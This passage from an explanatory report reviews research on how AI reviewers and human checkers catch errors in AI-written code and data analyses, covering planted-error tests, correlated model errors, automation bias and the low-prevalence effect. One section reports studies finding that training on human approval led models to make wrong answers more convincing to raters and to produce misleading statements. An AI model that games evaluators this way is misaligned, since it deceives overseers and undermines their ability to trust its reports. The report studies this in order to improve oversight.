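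GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually after working out the answer from the code. For example, it calculated that a value reported as 1,000 should be 1. In two of the 23 cases, its calculation was wrong.

The AI reviewer also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean items. Dong read these flags and found that 8 pointed to real mistakes in how the items had been prepared, such as a wrong unit label. Excluding those eight items lowers the false alarm rate from 16% (12 of 74) to 6% (4 of 66). Studies that count every flag on supposedly clean work as a false alarm may therefore make AI reviewers look worse than they are.

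The 92% catch rate was measured under easy conditions, where each result was a single number or a short list that the model could work out by hand. The table shows how much the rates varied with the material. The model read each item four times in the first two tests and eight times in the others, and an item counted as flagged if any reading raised a serious objection.

| Material | Faulty items flagged | Clean or correct items flagged |
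|---|---|---|
| Fabricated results | 23 of 25 (92%) | 12 of 74 (16%) |
| Data tables of 120 rows | 65 of 140 (46%) | 4 of 140 (3%) |
| Scientific code | 73% | 36% |
| General code that had passed its visible tests | 30% | 16% |

The model was fairly good at detecting inconsistent values in the data tables. It flagged as impossible an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres, which exposed a value in the wrong unit. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows. A short program can count duplicates, so a second AI should run code on the data where possible instead of only reading it.

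For scientific code, the instructions made a large difference. When they began with the whole research problem, the model flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones, in some cases because a program written for one step did not solve the whole problem. The rates in the table come from instructions that covered only that step.

Repeated readings helped little. A single reading of the scientific code flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. If a fifth of all programs were wrong, a program that passed would still have an 11% chance of being wrong after one reading and a 10% chance after eight. The extra readings would nearly double the false alarms. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeats found no additional errors.

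### The AI replication games

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helped people check published research. At seven events in 2024, before AI agents could reliably run other people's code, 288 researchers worked in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper using its data and code, look for coding errors, and suggest further tests.

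Some teams used no AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to look at the paper, code or data themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

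A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims. Teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The differences in how many minor errors they found could be due to chance.

The teams used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and AI has since become far better at reproducing results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Without human help, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. The tasks differed from those in the games, and the study did not test whether the agents noticed coding errors.

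Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. With only the available files, Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised it 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper. When asking a second AI to redo a calculation, it is therefore safer to withhold the first AI's answer until the second has finished.

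*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new code from a paper's description, compares the output with the published results, and revises the code until they match closely or it runs out of attempts. A mismatch can reveal a detail that the paper left out. But a match after many revisions is weak evidence that the paper is right, because the system may have reached the published number by trial and error.

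### Why different models miss the same errors

AI models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this with 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

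All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Judging sentences is quite different from finding errors in technical work, and the benefit of having several AI judges vote varies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, estimates that its 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still did better than any single judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Using judges from different families therefore helps, but much of the correlation remains.

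A vote discards an error that only one model flags, while the pooled lists in the planted-error studies keep it. Pooling is how Litvak's systems found 22 more errors together than the best one found alone, but it also keeps every false alarm. In Dong's test of general code, 20 readings by models from three families flagged 48% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones.

### Errors that only a specialist would notice

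Zietsman (2026) tested models on the kind of error they seem especially likely to miss together. First, Claude reviewed five short programs with textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and found every bug in all five attempts. Zietsman then planted bugs that counted as errors only under the conventions of a particular field, and had four models review five such programs, again five times each.

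One program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30 and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. Gemini caught this every time and the other three models never did. Claude stated in all five attempts that the swapped values were the correct international rule. Another program broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. None of the four models caught this in any of the 20 attempts.

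The experiment was small, two of the four models came from the Claude family, and the bugs were chosen to be obscure. It still shows that checking with a different model helps when that model has learned the relevant rule, and that agreement between models is little evidence that they are right when none of them has learned it.

Writing the rule down can make such an error much easier to find. In an earlier run, Zietsman realised that the AI could compare each program's code with its description, which stated the conventions. Zietsman had to remove the conventions to test the model without this help, but an ordinary user would do better to include them.

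Dong's results also suggest that missing information is a common problem. Models from three families read the faulty general programs and failed to flag 57 of them. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of these, the task description did not specify what the program should do. A reviewer with the same incomplete description can easily make the same assumption as the programmer.

### When a second model adds information

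A second AI is most useful when it has information the first lacked or receives evidence the first did not use, such as the documentation for a data file, a written definition, or the result of a new test. If it receives only the first AI's script and explanation, it may repeat the first AI's assumptions, even if the two come from different companies.

It isn't clear how much the company behind the checking model matters by itself. In Dong's test of scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged far more of the faulty programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 than Haiku itself did. But Terra also flagged more of the correct programs, and the two models differ in ability, so the result doesn't show that a model is worse at checking its own work.

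In the readmission example, if the second AI receives the script and the analyst's original request, it has a good chance of noticing the boundary fault, because "within 30 days" in the request doesn't match "< 30" in the script. It may well also ask how ill the patients were, since comparing groups that differed from the start is a familiar problem in medical research. From the script alone, it could warn that the merge might duplicate rows and that the regression might drop some, but it couldn't determine whether either had happened. With the data and permission to run code, it could find the 10,800 rows after the merge and the 8,800 in the regression within seconds.

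Whether a second AI catches the unit fault depends more on what the analyst supplies. Given the printed mean of $1.2 million, it would probably flag the error. Given only a column called "cost", it could assume dollars for the same reason the first AI did, unless the analyst also supplies the documentation for the billing file.

Some rules may not be public. If the hospital doesn't count planned return visits as readmissions, and the analyst doesn't tell either AI, both could count those visits and agree on the wrong rate.

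## How attention and trust change what people catch

A second AI can produce a list of possible errors, but a person usually decides whether to read it and whether to accept the work. Someone who has seen an AI's last twenty scripts work will probably expect the next one to work too. People therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in experiments, where participants usually know there may be errors.

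### Overseeing a coding agent

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) was closer to everyday conditions than most. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each asked a coding agent for six short programs. Two programs were correct, two failed an automatic test, and two passed the test but contained a silent error. Participants could submit a program only after it passed the test, and the instructions warned them that the test covered only basic functions.

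The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). They rarely relied on the automatic test alone when accepting a program, but much of their extra checking couldn't have revealed the error.

| What the participant did | Programs, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
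| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two errors without going through all these steps.)

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this bug. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced this kind of evidence of a bug but didn't recognize it.

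In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed an error (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This fits the survey finding that confidence was not reliably linked to checking. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants had found the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose error they found and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference is probably time spent fixing the error.

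After three programs, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent errors before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they chose more relevant ones and understood the results better. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, so the increase doesn't show the effect of expecting errors alone.

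The 28% catch rate is probably the better guide to everyday work, but it could be too high or too low. Two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, far more than most users would tolerate, which should have made people suspicious. But one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The catch rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different set of errors could have given a very different average.

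### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, first attracted attention in aviation. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In the readmission example, an analyst might copy the $12,444 into a report or assume that the comparison between patients is fair because the AI gave no warning.

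The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were also misled, but their accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

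*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice contained added errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the faulty advice affected only those three cases, the loss in them was about twice as large.

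All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't prevent the harm, and the trial had no untrained group to show whether it may have reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors given faulty advice would have done better alone.

Doctors also miss errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Reviewing these drafts is closer to checking an AI's report than diagnosis is, because the AI had already written something the doctor could simply send.

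Even people who notice an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more reassuring results. Pathologists did better with an AI's help, and a wrong AI prediction led them into an error in only 0.2% of observations. This rate is low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Of those 120 wrong predictions, 12 (10%) led pathologists into an error, which is still far better than the radiologists did with the rigged suggestions.

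*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, concludes that the evidence on time pressure is mixed and that its effect may depend on the task. A lack of time limits how many checks someone can make, but it doesn't always make them more willing to believe the AI.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have mostly studied it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the best-known result, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

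The main reason is that people want stronger evidence before they report a target. Suppose we could score how suspicious a checker finds each piece of work. Scores for correct work follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for faulty work have the same spread but a mean of 2.5. If the checker flags everything above 1, they will miss 7% of the faulty work and flag 16% of the correct work. If they raise the threshold to 2, they will miss 31% of the faulty work and flag only 2% of the correct work, even though they can tell the two apart just as well as before.

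Raising the threshold can be sensible. If 10 of 1,000 scripts are faulty, the higher threshold avoids about 135 false alarms and misses about 2.4 more faulty scripts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a faulty script does, but the checker may have raised the threshold without consciously deciding to.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People reliably became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect too. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the published average, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects.

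Inattention probably contributes as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets present in either 10% or 50% of the images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

No experiment seems to have varied how often errors occur in AI-written code or analyses and measured how many of those errors people catch. The effect probably exists there too, but it could be weaker than in visual search. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Someone who approves an AI's script often doesn't find out whether they were right.

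The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed a program's silent error in 12 of 24 cases when the program just before it had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when a correct program came in between. Seeing one correct program may have made them less careful, though the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people.

AI reviewers can respond to error rates too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts about companies' financial statements. It could look up one line at a time, with each lookup taking a stated 3 minutes, and a missed error would waste 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so it would save time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts were faulty. The model checked more when told that errors were more common, but not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. The experiment provides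 no direct evidence about people, but the same calculation can help anyone decide how long to spend on a check.

### What users ask when Claude produces a finished document

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations people had with Claude in one week of January 2026. An AI classified whether each conversation contained any of 11 useful behaviours, such as stating a goal clearly or asking the model to explain its reasoning. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

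| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

When people wanted a finished product, they gave more instructions but questioned the result less. The drop in questioning was largest for missing context, which is a concern because omissions are already hard to notice. People may question polished results less because they assume the work is finished.

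Anthropic gives two other explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as web page designs. People may also check artifacts outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. That seems likely for code, since running it was the most common check in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The differences are also only a few percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that people do check elsewhere. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. But people may exaggerate how often they do this.

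### Do people look less carefully at AI-written code?

Engineers don't necessarily look less carefully at code when they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 engineers as they each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some sections to an invented AI tool. Some engineers saw a section with the label and others saw the same section without it, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

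The engineers looked longer at the sections with the AI label, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes jumped no further from one point to the next in these sections than in the others, which suggests that they weren't skipping more of the code. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same standards, and 14 said they used the prompt shown in the label to work out what the code should do.

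The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the engineers found. Looking longer may not have helped, since in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, eye movements did not reliably distinguish people who found an error from those who missed it. The engineers also knew they were in a study, and a session of about an hour can't show what happens after months of reviewing an AI's work.

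In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests from 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

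Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers also commented less. That argument is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The AI agents improved during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a similar rise in approval, but it used the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support.

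Newer evidence points the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen to nearly 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Both studies could be right, because the first followed individual reviewers and the second counted pull requests that nobody reviewed. More people may now review AI-written code while each of them gradually looks less closely.

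It is unclear what counts as a review of AI-written code. For 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it, while 21.5% of human-written ones were looked at only by their author. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who asked for it counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

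*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more willing to review a pull request if it had a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. They did not treat AI authorship in itself as a reason to reject one. The three conditions are sensible, but an AI can also write a convincing statement of purpose for faulty code.

### How training on approval can hide errors

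AI companies train models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then making answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters notice crashes and untidy formatting but miss wrong joins, the training discourages only the problems they notice. It then makes the output look better without necessarily making it more correct.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming problems. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

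*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training raised the share of answers with the highest rating to more than 80%, but also increased unverified claims and true but misleading statements. On political questions, these increases were only about 4%.

One possible remedy is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that raters who judge an answer immediately have to guess how useful it will be. Models trained on ratings given after a simulation of the consequences were more useful than models trained on immediate ratings. For a data analysis, this would mean rating the script after someone had compared its result with the truth, but often nobody makes that comparison.

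### How removing visible errors lowers the catch rate

AI output can also become harder to check without any training of this kind. An agent that runs and corrects its own code mostly removes the easily noticed errors, so the ones left for the next person to find tend to be harder to notice.

Suppose a collection of scripts contains 100 faults, 70 visible and 30 silent. A person catches 80% of the visible faults and 15% of the silent ones. Now suppose an AI first removes 90% of the visible faults and 20% of the silent ones, and the same person checks what is left. These numbers are hypothetical.

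| | Visible | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults without the AI's corrections | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| The person catches | 56 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| Faults after the AI's corrections | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| The person catches | 5.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

The person's catch rate falls from about 60% to about 30% (9.2 of 31), even though they check exactly as well as before. A catch rate measured on an older model's output can therefore be much higher than the rate for a newer model's output.

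The finished work is still better, because 21.8 faults remain instead of 39.5. Even if the person stopped checking altogether, only 31 would remain. But someone who used to find 60 faults and now finds nine may conclude that the work is almost free of errors, even though they miss more than two faults for every one they find. If they then check less carefully, the catch rate will fall further.

Automatic checks can catch some kinds of errors far more often than others. Yan and colleagues' checks removed about 70% of the errors in transforming data but only about 11% of errors in selecting it.

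### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making people commit to an answer before they see an AI's can reduce their reliance on it. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this makes them less likely to follow wrong advice. This is another reason to write down expected values before looking at an AI's results, although it works only for people who know enough to make useful predictions.

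The AI's explanations are a less reliable aid to catching errors. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can make people rely more on wrong answers, but that they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not fix this. In the readmission example, a printed row count is therefore probably more useful than a paragraph about how the AI joined the tables.

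Listing what the work should contain and checking for each item may help catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this with AI checkers that compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. A checker that gave one overall score ranked an incomplete note below the complete version 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listing the facts from the transcript first and checking them one by one raised this to 79%. But when checkers judged single notes instead of comparing two versions, the most practical version of the checker caught only 21% of the incomplete notes, with a false alarm rate of 2%. The study did not test whether lists also help people.

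In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts to reduce the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. The researchers had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that was present in 10% of the images. The researchers added 50 trials and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T. About half of the students saw a T in every added trial, and the others had one in half of the added trials. Both versions helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary trials.

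The benefit depended on how similar the planted targets were to the real ones. When people searched for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that researchers planted more often. A team could use the same method by occasionally planting a fault in an AI's script before a colleague reviews it and revealing the fault afterwards. If the team planted only unit faults, reviewers would probably get better at noticing wrong units but not at noticing missing adjustments.

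Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, which might be better spent having a second person check the same work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not detect more cancers than having two people examine each image.

Researchers are also testing ways to remind people that AI can be wrong. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial, still recruiting in March 2026, in which doctors will see how accurate the AI usually is and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The confidence signal will help only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the readmission example, an AI that never considered how ill the patients were would have no reason to mark its result as uncertain.
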